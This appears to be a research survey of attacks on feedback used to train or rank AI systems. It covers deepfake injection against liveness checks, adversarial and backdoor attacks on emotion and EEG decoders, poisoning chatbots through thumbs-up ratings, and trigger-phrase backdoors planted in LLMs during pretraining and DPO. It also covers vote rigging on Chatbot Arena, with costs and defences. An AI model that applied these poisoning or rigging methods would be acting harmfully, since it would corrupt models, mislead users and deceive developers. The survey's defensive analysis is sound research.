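An app can also check where the video comes from, for instance by looking for signs that someone has tampered with the phone or replaced its camera with software. Laboratories in several countries test such products against a European specification, CEN/TS 18099, which covers only injection attacks. Tests with masks and screens fall under a separate international standard, according to the Swedish standards institute's summary of the new edition (SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026)). A certificate for one kind of attack is therefore not evidence that a product can detect the other.

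Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance* describes how BixeLab, a biometrics laboratory, tested a liveness product from Advance.AI. The lab tried to inject morphed photos, deepfakes, 3D avatars and reenactment videos, in which one person's expressions drive another's face. None got through within the scope of the test. Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reported in October that Idemia's product also blocked every attack in a BixeLab evaluation.

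Other good results come from the vendors themselves:

- Aware said that its product stopped all 600 injection attempts and rejected no real users, according to ID Tech Wire (2026).
- Oz Forensics announced the same two results, zero missed attacks and zero rejected users, for its web, Android and iPhone versions, as told in Biometric Update's *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics’ biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud*.
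- iProov (2026) puts the share of real users its product rejected at 1.3%, and notes that the specification allows up to 15%.

These scores are less reassuring than they seem. The American programme that accredits testing laboratories doesn't yet cover injection tests, so BixeLab described its evaluation of Advance.AI as closely aligned with the specification, without claiming accreditation. Companies also have little reason to publicise a failed test. Performance varied enormously in the DHS rounds, which included weak systems' results.

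If 600 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.5%, at 95% confidence. But the attempts on Aware's product were not independent, because the testers used at most 40 combinations of ten kinds of fake material and four ways of inserting it. If each combination either always works or never does, the test amounts to 40 trials, and the upper limit rises to about 7% of combinations. An adaptive attacker would look for combinations that work, including some that the laboratory never tried.

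DHS may soon provide a better comparison. In September, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reported that the department was extending its tests to both. An international standard for injection tests should follow in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). Voices have received less attention. According to a presentation on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, the European specification is meant for several kinds of biometric data, but its main target for now is face recognition.

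All these products are designed to protect logins and new accounts, where a company can require people to use its own phone app. A company has less control over the user's device when its chatbot runs in an ordinary web browser. Cameras that cryptographically sign their video would help against injected video, but not against masks or acting.

### Fooling the emotion decoder

An attacker can also leave the reaction as it is and exploit weaknesses in the decoder. A small change to each of thousands of input numbers can add up to a large change in the result. In a very simple decoder that multiplies each input by a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* and adds up the products, changing every input by at most ε can move the score by

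$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

In a simple decoder with 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, changing every input by 0.02 in the right direction moves the score by 2. A listener might not notice such a change in a recording, but it could be enough to turn "displeased" into "pleased". Real decoders are more complicated, so attackers estimate the right direction from the decoder itself or from a similar one.

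#### Voices

In one earlier experiment that Facchinetti and colleagues describe, small changes to the sound wave raised the error rate of one emotion decoder from 16% to 48% and of another from 15% to 42.5%. The decoders chose between two classes, so guessing would have produced an error rate of 50%. Altered recordings made for one of the decoders also worked on the other. In a second experiment, the attackers added faint background noise without knowing how the decoder worked internally, and error rates reached about 57% and 67% on two collections of speech. Training the decoder on altered recordings lowered the error rates by only about 10 percentage points.

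Facchinetti and colleagues tried seven kinds of attack on their own decoder. All seven significantly reduced its accuracy, with minor differences between the three languages and between male and female voices.

Someone faking feedback needs the system to give a particular answer, usually approval. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a review of attacks on systems that use bodily signals, distinguishes attacks that produce a chosen answer from those that cause any wrong one. If a system chooses only between approval and complaint, any error on a complaint produces approval. But a decoder that chooses among seven emotions could mistake an angry voice for a frightened one, which wouldn't give the attacker the approval they need.

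#### Faces

Attackers can print some of these changes and wear them. Wu and colleagues mention specially designed glasses that fooled a face recognition system. *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches* (Sayyafzadeh, Chi and Bernadin, 2026) describes generating small image patches that blend into a cheek or forehead. It also cites earlier work in which patches made a decoder classify anger as happiness.

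Someone who controls their own camera may have little reason to make hidden changes to the video, since they could smile or inject a video of someone who does. Hidden changes are more useful when a human reviewer might look at the video, or when malicious software alters an honest user's recorded reactions without their knowledge. They are also useful for signals that people can't easily act out.

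#### Backdoors in brain-signal decoders

In the clearest example, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor in a brain-signal decoder by altering its training data, as described in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*. One of their datasets resembles the kind of reward signal used for the simulated robot arm. It contains recordings of brain activity from sixteen people using a program that let them spell with their brain signals. The decoder had to tell from these recordings whether the program had just got a letter right or wrong. The dataset labels them "good-feedback" and "bad-feedback".

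The researchers took recordings from one person, added a faint, regular electrical pulse, labelled them all as good feedback and mixed them into the training data. The training data had about 220 altered recordings for 2,200 clean ones, a ratio of 10%. The decoder learned to associate the pulse with good feedback. The researchers then added the pulse to recordings of bad feedback from people whose recordings were not used in training, and counted how often the decoder classified them as good. The three pulse strengths below are 10%, 20% and 30% of the normal variation in the brain signal.

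| Decoder | Strong pulse, clean training data | Weak pulse, poisoned data | Medium pulse, poisoned data | Strong pulse, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet (small neural network) | 9% | 17% | 77% | 91% |
| DeepCNN (larger neural network) | 28% | 65% | 95% | 99% |
| Older statistical method | 8% | 50% | 87% | 96% |

The decoders correctly classified about 64% to 68% of ordinary recordings whether or not they had been trained on poisoned data, so a routine accuracy test wouldn't have revealed the backdoor. The attacker also didn't have to know when a recording started, because the researchers had varied the pulse's timing during training.

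Smaller amounts of poison also worked. With 6% of the data poisoned, the attack on EEGNet succeeded about 60% of the time on the good-and-bad-feedback dataset. On another dataset, in which people watched for a particular image, poisoning 1% of the data was enough for an 80% success rate. On a third, in which people imagined moving their hands or feet, an older decoder was less vulnerable, and even the strongest pulse worked only 38% of the time.

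In *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) replaced the pulse with a filter that slightly mixes the signals from different electrodes. When they altered 5% of the training data, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests. They also designed filters that lowered an unpoisoned decoder's accuracy to chance. The distortion was barely visible in the recordings they showed.

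The robot arm's reward was 1 − *p*, where *p* was the estimated probability of an error. If a backdoored decoder classed every recording with the pulse as good feedback, *p* would stay below 0.5 and the reward above 0.5, however badly the arm had moved. The attacker could then reward any movement by adding the pulse to the recording.

This attacker needs more access than the ordinary user assumed so far, because they have to get altered recordings into the decoder's training data. Someone who helps collect the data could do that, as could someone who publishes a poisoned dataset that developers download. The experiments added the pulse to stored recordings, so they don't show how reliably it would work through a headset on a moving head.

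### From a fooled decoder to a changed model

None of these tests involved training a robot or chatbot on the faked reactions. DHS and the laboratories counted fakes that got past a security check, while the voice and brain-signal researchers counted recordings that a decoder misread. Earlier experiments with sketches and a simulated robot arm used real people's reactions to improve a model's output. The threat to feedback is an inference from these separate results. Its least certain step is how a decoder trained on real faces reads an expression that software has transferred from one face to another.

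That step makes a large difference. In the earlier example, where approval counts as +1 and disapproval as −1, each honest approval read with 66% accuracy contributes 0.32 on average. If the decoder always reads fake disapproval correctly, each fake contributes −1, and the fakes cancel the honest reactions once they make up 24% of the total. If the decoder reads the deepfakes correctly only 60% of the time, each contributes −0.2 on average, and they must make up 62% of the total. At 50% accuracy, the deepfakes average zero, so they can dilute the honest approval but not reverse it.

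An attacker with a copy of the decoder could try many expressions and keep the ones that produce the clearest readings. Without a copy, they would have to judge a smile by eye and hope the decoder classifies it the same way.

Researchers could test this directly with the recordings from the Amsterdam museum. They could transfer a chosen expression onto some visitors' faces, run the decoder on all the videos, train the game character on the decoder's guesses, and repeat with different shares of altered videos. They would have to use the group with the most readable expressions, because the character barely learned from the other groups' faces, even in unaltered videos.

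## Poisoning a chatbot through its rating buttons

An attacker who adds fake profiles to a recommender system decides what those profiles contain. A chatbot's rating buttons offer less control, because users can rate only what the chatbot has written. If the model has never been exposed to a false claim, it won't make that claim on its own, so the attacker has no such response to reward.

Hillel and colleagues got around this by putting the false claim in the prompt for the chatbot to repeat. In one experiment, the claim was that an animal called a wag lives in the African jungle. The attacker wrote a prompt with two statements, one describing the wag and one denying that it exists, and asked the chatbot to repeat one of them at random. The attacker then gave the response a thumbs up if it repeated the false statement and a thumbs down if it repeated the true one.

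A preference the model learns from ratings on this odd request can carry over to other prompts, because the model uses the same parameters to answer all of them. To make that more likely, a second version of the prompt ends with the question an ordinary user would ask, "What is a wag?"

### Why near-even odds work best

If an attacker ordered the chatbot to repeat the false claim, training on the rating would change little. The chatbot would comply almost every time, so a thumbs up would mostly reward it for following an instruction it already follows.

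A short calculation makes this clearer. Let *p* be the probability that the chatbot gives the false answer rather than the true one, and write it as *p* = σ(*s*), where *s* is the difference between the model's internal scores for the two answers. Training on a thumbs up for the false answer raises log *p*. How hard the rating pushes on *s* depends on

$$\frac{d\log p}{ds} = 1-p$$

At *p* = 0.99 the push is only 0.01, and at *p* = 0.5 it is 0.5. A very rare false answer would get an even stronger push, but the attacker would seldom see one to reward. The average push per attempt is the chance that the false answer appears multiplied by the push it then gets:

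$$p(1-p)$$

This is largest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls to about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 99%. A thumbs down for the true answer has the same average effect, so an attacker who uses both buttons still does best at even odds.

It was easy to get near-even odds of a model giving the false statement. GPT-5 gave it 43% of the time, and Qwen 2.5, a much smaller model with 7 billion parameters, gave it 47% of the time. Zephyr, another 7-billion-parameter model, included it in 68% of its replies, sometimes with extra text around it.

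### What 200 false ratings changed

The researchers then simulated a company retraining its chatbot on a batch of 2,000 rated answers. Of these, 200 were poisoned, and the other 1,800 came from a public dataset that stood in for honest users' ratings. The main experiments used Zephyr and KTO, the training method that learns from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

Scripts assembled the prompts, answers and ratings without anyone clicking a rating button. The experiment therefore tested how such ratings affect training, but not whether a company would have collected them.

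To see what the model had learned, the researchers removed the instruction to choose at random. They asked it to pick the correct one of two statements and, separately, to answer open questions such as "What is a wag?" GPT-4o judged the open answers. For comparison, they trained a model on false claims written directly into the training data, which an ordinary user couldn't do. All the results below come from batches of 2,000 with 10% poisoned.

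| Attack | Training method | False or insecure option chosen | Appeared in open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims written directly into the data | KTO | 97% | 93% |
| Wag, ratings only | KTO | 51% | no clear effect |
| Wag, ratings only, with the question added | KTO | 65% | no clear effect |
| Fake financial news, ratings only | KTO | 80.7% | no clear effect |
| Insecure code, ratings only | KTO | 53% | 60% |
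| Wag, ratings only | DPO | 11% | 5% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about wags 5% of the time. The rise to 51% is large, but choosing at random between the two options would give 50%. The simpler prompt therefore left the model with no clear preference on whether wags exist. Adding the question produced a modest preference for the false answer.

The fake news included a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 share index. The attack raised the rate at which the model chose such headlines from 34% to 80.7%, a substantial increase. The model probably chose them so often before the attack because small models tend to make things up when asked about the markets.

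In the code experiment, the attacker rewarded programs that turned off a security check when fetching data from a cryptocurrency exchange. The check confirms that the program is connected to the real exchange, not an impostor. The program still runs normally without the check, so a programmer might not notice that it's missing.

A short general-knowledge test would not have revealed the poisoning. After the wag attack, the model scored around 60%, compared with 63.2% before any training.

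### Why honest ratings didn't cancel the false ones

Hillel and colleagues varied the amounts of poisoned and honest data in the fake-news experiment to test whether honest feedback would cancel out the attack. The attack had a statistically significant effect with only 100 poisoned examples. With 100 honest examples for every poisoned one, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. The number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the batch.

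The researchers say this happens because the false ratings all push the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and mostly don't counteract them. For example, a good rating for a cake recipe doesn't correct a false claim about share prices.

Honest ratings of the same question should counteract the attack, but the researchers didn't include any. Many users would ask a real chatbot about the stock market, and some would give accurate answers a thumbs up. The 73% result is therefore more relevant to obscure subjects, where the attacker may be the only person giving ratings.

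If a commercial model were as easy to change as this one, the $623 estimated earlier for 100 undetected ratings would probably not deter someone who stood to profit from the false claim.

### Why open questions were harder to poison

The attack mostly failed on open questions, which people ask chatbots far more often than they ask which of two statements is true. The researchers tried batches of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples with 10%, 30% or 40% of the data poisoned, or up to 2,000 false ratings. In the wag and financial-news experiments, the model gave the same kind of answer as before the attack. The false claim appeared in open answers only in a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, where it showed up in 16% of them.

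Ratings can change open answers, since false claims written directly into the data appeared in 93% of them. The prompts probably explain why the ratings-only version had a different result. The direct version trained the model to give the false answer to the plain question, while the ratings-only version trained it to prefer one of two statements already in the prompt. A two-option question also presents both statements, so it resembles the ratings-only attack more closely than an open question does, which may partly explain the high multiple-choice scores.

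The researchers also trained the models differently for the two kinds of test. For open answers, they made each training step one-fifth as large and went through the data three times instead of once, to keep the model from losing its ability to write normally. The multiple-choice results came from harsher training than the model could safely take when it had to write its own answers. A company would not release a model that had stopped writing normally, so the gentler settings are probably more realistic.

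Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60% of open answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than replacing what it knows. Programs that skip the security check are common, so a model will have seen many of them, and the attacker only has to make one familiar style more likely than another. By the same reasoning, a preference for one company's product might be easier to plant than an invented fact, although the researchers did not test this.

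### Is the DPO result "comparable"?

Hillel and colleagues repeated the wag experiment with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, and called the effects "comparable" to those of KTO, which isn't a fair description of the results for two-option questions. KTO raised the share of false choices from 5% to 51% or 65%, an increase of 46 or 60 percentage points. The 11% reported for DPO could be either the share of false choices, which would mean an increase of only six points, or the increase itself. Even an 11-point increase would be less than a quarter of the smaller KTO increase.

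The 5% for open answers is no worse than KTO's result with the same amount of data, but it is small enough that a few errors by GPT-4o could account for much of it. Hillel and colleagues say in their 2026 abstract that the effects persist under both methods. DPO may well be vulnerable, but it was much more resistant than KTO in this experiment.

This is surprising because KTO is supposed to give less weight to ratings that contradict what the model has learned. But that protection depends on honest ratings of similar answers, and the batch had no honest ratings of answers about wags. DPO's resistance would help only companies that collect comparisons between answers.

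### Could a company filter out the prompts?

Requests to choose randomly between two supplied statements are unusual, especially 200 of them about one subject, so a company could discard them before training. But a filter that looks for one phrase would not be enough, because the researchers found that using several differently worded prompts worked as well as using one in the multiple-choice tests and slightly better in the open ones.

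Hillel and colleagues say they have informed major chatbot providers about the attack. They tested only models that anyone can download, and note that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not examine. Their experiments show that ratings alone can change which facts a small model prefers and how it writes code, but it is still unknown whether ratings could do the same to a commercial chatbot.

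### An earlier attack that needed no ratings

In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to poison a model using only prompts. They attacked a kind of training in which a developer collects users' prompts, has the model answer them again, and scores the new answers with a reward model. The attackers therefore never see the new answers or choose their ratings.

Instead, they look for mistakes in the reward model. Chen and his co-authors searched for prompts that mentioned a chosen word, such as a politician's name, and led to toxic answers that the reward model still scored highly. Training on such answers should make the model more toxic whenever that word appears. They found some of these prompts by testing existing ones on a small public model and a stand-in reward model. They made others by adding a computer-generated string of characters designed to draw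 out a particular answer.

The attack would need few people. Users of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, contributed about 38 prompts each to its training data, so the researchers estimated that two to ten people could supply 1% of a set of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts.

They tested the attack on Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. The table shows how much higher the toxicity score was when a prompt contained the chosen word than when it didn't. Without an attack, the word lowered the score by 6%.

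| Share of prompts poisoned | Existing prompts | Prompts with a generated string |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +27% | +227% |
| 5% | +8% | +36% |
| 10% | +40% | +37% |
| 20% | +157% | +79% |
| 50% | +50% | +56% |

The 227% increase is from 0.078 to 0.254. It is the largest effect in the table but came from the smallest amount of poison, and such uneven results suggest that chance played a large part. In one test on a smaller model, randomly selected prompts containing the word led to more toxic answers (0.256) than either kind of specially chosen prompt (0.235 and 0.199).

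The results don't support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that such an attack on any model trained on users' prompts was "potentially inevitable". The reward models in the experiments were simple classifiers that checked for toxicity or negative sentiment, and a better one would give high scores to fewer toxic answers. The models are also old. But the experiment still shows that users have some influence over a model if a company trains on their prompts, even if it ignores their ratings.

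### Votes that rank chatbots

Users' votes can also affect a model's public reputation. Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, is a website where a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. It ranks models by scores calculated from the votes with the Bradley-Terry formula.

A high rank is good advertising. Companies also test unreleased models on the site, so false votes could influence which version of a model they release. The site had hosted more than 300 such tests and collected over 3 million votes by the time LMArena published *Celebrating Community Impact*.

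Hiding the models' names is meant to stop people from voting for a favourite, but models have recognisable writing styles. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, trained a simple program to recognise a chosen model from the words in its answer. With well-chosen prompts, the program was right more than 95% of the time for most models. Asking a model who it is also works, but the site discards votes when an answer contains a model's name.

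An attacker can then vote for the target whenever it appears, but it seldom does. In simulations based on past votes, the attacker needed 3,127 votes to move a model from fifth place to first, but had to enter about 206,000 prompts to find enough comparisons that included that model. Lower-ranked models had fewer votes and were easier to move. Raising the last of 129 models by four places took 381 votes and 24,000 prompts.

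#### How a vote between two models moves a third

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to raise a model's ranking by also rigging votes in comparisons that don't include it. This works because the Bradley-Terry formula estimates every model's score from all the votes, so each score depends partly on how that model's opponents have done against other models.

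Suppose models T and A have met 100 times and won 50 votes each, so the formula gives them equal scores. Model B has beaten A by 52 votes to 48, which puts B about 0.08 points above both. T and B have never met. An attacker who wants to promote T now adds ten votes for A against B. A then leads B by 58 to 52, and its score rises to about 0.11 points above B's. T is still level with A, so it also overtakes B without receiving any new votes.

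On the real site, most models have been compared with many others, so one vote has a much smaller effect. But an attacker who can identify both models in a comparison can work out which result would help the target most and vote for it every time.

Min and colleagues tested this offline with about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. The table shows how many places models gained on average, from an average starting position of 92nd, if the attacker always knows which models wrote the answers.

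| Comparisons the attacker saw | Voting only when the target appeared | Voting in every comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 6 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

According to the paper's abstract, rigging "only hundreds of new votes" can improve a model's rank. A few hundred might be enough to overtake a close rival. But the detailed results start at 5,000 votes, which produced a gain of five places, or about one place per 1,000 votes.

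Leading models were harder to move up the rankings. In a further test on 22 models with 20,000 false votes, those already in the top ten gained between zero and three places. The attack therefore works best on low-ranked models, which would probably gain less publicity from rising from 92nd to 82nd than a leading model would from rising from second to first.

In a more realistic test, the attacker had to guess the models' identities and could not control what other people did. This test used only 25 models and about 23,000 past votes. The attacker's program identified the right model roughly 79% of the time. The targets rose by an average of three places when the attacker could see only the public scores, and five when the attacker could see the full voting history.

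Honest votes offered little protection here too. In another simulation, adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the target's gain by only about one place. Honest voters weren't trying to lower the target's rank, so their votes mostly confirmed the existing scores.

#### What an attack would cost

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil\frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

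Here *N* is the number of prompts and votes the attacker needs, and *m* is the number the site allows per account. The other terms are the price of an account, the cost of each action and the one-off cost of building the program that recognises models. The researchers put this last cost at $440.

With no limits on accounts and no charge per action, the attack costs little more than $440. If the site allowed 100 actions per account and verified a phone number for each account, moving a model from fifth to first with 206,000 prompts would take 2,060 accounts. Verifying them at the American price of 26 cents each would add about $536 and bring the total to $976, so phone checks alone would do little to discourage a company that wanted the top spot.

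Attacks look much more expensive if the site refuses repeated prompts. According to Huang and colleagues, the attacker would have to train the recognition program again for each prompt, at about $2.20 per prompt, or roughly $453,000 for 206,000 prompts. But Min's team built a program that could also recognise models from their answers to prompts it had not been trained on. When tested on answers to such prompts from the site itself, it correctly identified each of three models 22 to 30 times out of 30. An attacker with a similar program could avoid most of the extra cost.

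#### Defences tested on past votes

Min and colleagues first tried suspending users who gave the same response many times in a row. Even when the rule allowed 100 repeats, it removed about 80% of the gain made by an attacker who abstained whenever the target was missing. But the attacker can get around the rule by varying the response in those cases.

A statistical test can check whether a person's votes differ from those of ordinary users. It caught attackers who voted randomly when the target was absent, as well as the version of Min's attack that uses the full voting history. When that attacker cast about a fifth of the votes honestly, detection fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its gain. The version that relies only on public scores was difficult to detect even without this change.

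An attacker can look normal by voting in line with the public ranking in comparisons that don't matter to the attack. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copies them also copies the errors. Larger alterations make the copying easier to spot but the public ranking less accurate.

Min's team also tried discarding surprising results. The filter removed a vote if the losing model had more than a 70% chance of winning, based on past scores. The attack still moved its target up by six or seven places, compared with nine or ten under the most lenient filter. The strict filter would also distort honest voting. A model that beats a rival 75% of the time would appear to win every vote between them, because the filter would remove all its losses.

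#### What the site has changed

Both teams warned the site's operators in 2024, before publishing their results. The site already had bot protection, limits on how often people could vote and a system for detecting malicious users. Huang and colleagues, who worked with the site's developers, reported in January 2025 that it was also adding a login and a CAPTCHA. The developers said they knew of no attempts to rig the ranking, but some of the simulated attacks were hard to detect, so real ones could have gone unnoticed.

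The simulations mostly assumed that every model was equally likely to appear. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* explains that the site shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. An attacker would therefore find a leading model sooner than the simulations suggest, and a weak one later.

According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models in March 2026, and has counted those votes towards its rankings since May. The site found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies, so it added terms to the Bradley-Terry calculation to correct for both. These corrections address honest voters' biases but don't address rigging. The additional votes should make the scores more stable,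 but the simulations suggest that a determined attacker could overcome a large number of honest votes.

The company announced no new measures against vote rigging in its changelog from May to October 2026, though it may prefer not to tell attackers about its defences. In June, it launched a separate ranking for AI agents, which uses signs of how well a session went, such as whether the user downloaded the resulting files, expressed disapproval or had to try again. Faking these signs takes more effort than clicking a vote button, because an attacker would have to run whole work sessions. But a bot that can use a website can also download a file or complain about an answer.

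## How many fake signals it takes

Hillel and colleagues used 200 false ratings in a batch of 2,000 to plant false claims in a chatbot. A large company might train on a million ratings. An attacker would then need 100,000 false ratings if success depends on their share of the total, but still only 200 if it depends on their number. In the second case, the ratings from honest users would offer little protection.

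The earlier vote count shows how either can be true. With 73% of honest users preferring answer A, 46 false votes for B were enough to tie against 100 honest votes. Against 10,000 honest votes, it takes 4,600, so the result depends on the share of false votes, not their number. But if the attacker votes only on prompts containing an odd phrase that nobody else types, no honest votes compete with the false ones, and a few may decide the result there however many people vote on other prompts. The two cases are not fully separate in real models, because training on some prompts also affects how a model answers others.

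### A fixed number of planted documents

The best evidence for a fixed number of poisoned samples comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, when a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models normally get more training text, so the largest got over 20 times as much as the smallest.

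The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Most began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on all four model sizes. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

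A second experiment used fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. Tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result.

These attackers wrote the text the model learned from, which someone clicking a rating button can't do. Writing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and 13 billion parameters is small for a commercial model. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch to German. Souly and colleagues also report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive later fine-tuning. They tried only three amounts of poison in the main experiment, so the minimum could still vary with model size between 100 and 250 documents.

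### When clean data helps the attacker

Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy trained on the resulting 5,000 lists, which contained no German words, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

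Models that start out identical can pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data, which is how the lists carried a preference for German. But with only Michael's lists to learn from, the model could not tell whether German went with the name or with the task of continuing lists. The other users' lists ruled out the task. Clarke and colleagues capture this in a simple formula:

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

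*L* is the fraction of the trait that the model shows when the trigger appears. The data contain *n<sub>p</sub>* poisoned and *n<sub>c</sub>* clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively.

With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for *a* and 1,500 for *c*, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. *L* also depends on the number of poisoned examples, and is 0.25 with 500 of them and 100,000 matching clean ones.

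With 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn to answer in German. It never did so when the researchers removed the names from the prompts or replaced the clean lists with general instructions.

Clarke and colleagues did not test ratings. If ratings behave the same way, honest votes on similar prompts could help a model learn exactly when to apply a false preference. A company that trained a test model on only the suspicious ratings might then find nothing wrong with them.

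### From 5% to 0.5% of preferences

Research on preference data has usually reported the share of the data that was poisoned. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning less than about 5% of the comparisons did not produce a universal backdoor in a model trained with RLHF. RankPoison, a 2024 attack by Jiongxiao Wang and colleagues, flipped people's choices between answers so that the model learned to write longer ones. Pathmanathan and colleagues later reported that poisoning 0.5% of the data could be enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained with DPO. PoisonBench, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues, also found such attacks feasible.

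These results don't show whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters. As Souly and colleagues point out, the earlier backdoor studies did not examine how an attack's success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

An attacker can flip somewhat fewer labels by choosing them carefully. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) started with RankPoison at a rate of 5%, or about 8,000 flips in a dataset of 160,800 comparisons. Different sets of flips can have nearly the same combined effect on a reward model, so the researchers searched for a smaller set that would have the same effect as the original.

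| Dataset and model | Fewer flips | Extra answer length, original attack | Extra answer length, reduced attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73,907 comparisons, Phi-3.5-mini | 13% | 44% | 40% |
| 73,907 comparisons, Llama 2 7B | 11% | 29% | 29% |
| 73,907 comparisons, Llama 2 13B | 8% | 25% | 37% |
| 160,800 comparisons, Phi-3.5-mini | 30% | 55% | 27% |
| 160,800 comparisons, Llama 2 7B | 30% | 108% | 87% |
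| 160,800 comparisons, Llama 2 13B | 20% | 163% | 127% |

The attackers could reduce the number of flips more on the larger dataset, but the attack also lost some of its effect there and still needed at least 5,500 flips. They couldn't reduce the number on a third dataset, which had only 3,820 comparisons. They could also change any label in the dataset, which an ordinary user can't do.

### What one flipped label does

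Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, show that in a simplified version of DPO, flipping a given label always changes the update by the same amount, whatever the model currently prefers. In this version, a model's preference for an answer depends on a weighted sum of fixed features, ψ. Flipping one label changes the gradient, which tells training how to adjust the weights, by

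$$\Delta g=\beta\,\big[\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)\big]$$

Here *y<sub>w</sub>* is the answer that won the honest vote and *y<sub>l</sub>* is the one that lost. The model's current weights do not appear in the formula. If the model gives the honest result a probability of 90%, the honest vote pushes towards the winner with a strength of 0.1 and the flipped vote pushes towards the loser with a strength of 0.9, so the total change is 1. At 50%, the strengths are 0.5 and 0.5, and the total is again 1.

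The attacker can therefore calculate each flip's effect before training and look for the smallest set of flips that adds up to the desired change. To reach a target model exactly, the number of flips must be at least

$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

where *g*<sup>†</sup> is the gradient of the honest training objective at the target model, or roughly how hard honest training pushes away from it. If that push has a strength of 20 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. If twice as many honest users vote the same way, the push roughly doubles and so does the minimum. Careful selection therefore doesn't remove the protection that honest votes give when they oppose the attacker's goal.

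Yang and colleagues tested their search methods on a public set of human preferences. One test required finding 7 flips among 50 comparisons, and another required finding 10 among 401. But the researchers had picked those flips in advance and defined the target as the result of making them. The tests therefore show how well the methods find a known solution, but not whether ten flips could make a model do something an attacker wants. Also, each flip has a constant effect only in the simplified model. In an ordinary neural network, the effect generally changes as training proceeds.

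### Attacks at two stages of training

Chatbot developers usually train a model on example answers before they train it on preferences. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned both stages. They used an ordinary-sounding phrase as a trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests. The poisoned comparisons contained the phrase and had their labels reversed. The results below are for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained with DPO in the second stage.

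| Poisoned refusals in the example answers | Poisoned comparisons | Attack success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| up to 4% | none | 0% |
| none | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| none | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Some of the backdoor seems to have survived clean preference training. It appeared to be gone in the first row, but a small dose of poisoned comparisons brought it back at full strength in the fourth.

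The two percentages in the fourth row refer to different datasets, so they can't be added, although Sanderson and colleagues describe them as a total budget of 1.5% split between two stages. The 0.5% is about 23 of 4,500 examples of refusals. Those 23 halved the share of poisoned comparisons needed for complete success, from 2% to 1%. Poisoned comparisons alone reached a success rate of 92.8%, which hardly fits the researchers' description of each single attack as apparently negligible.

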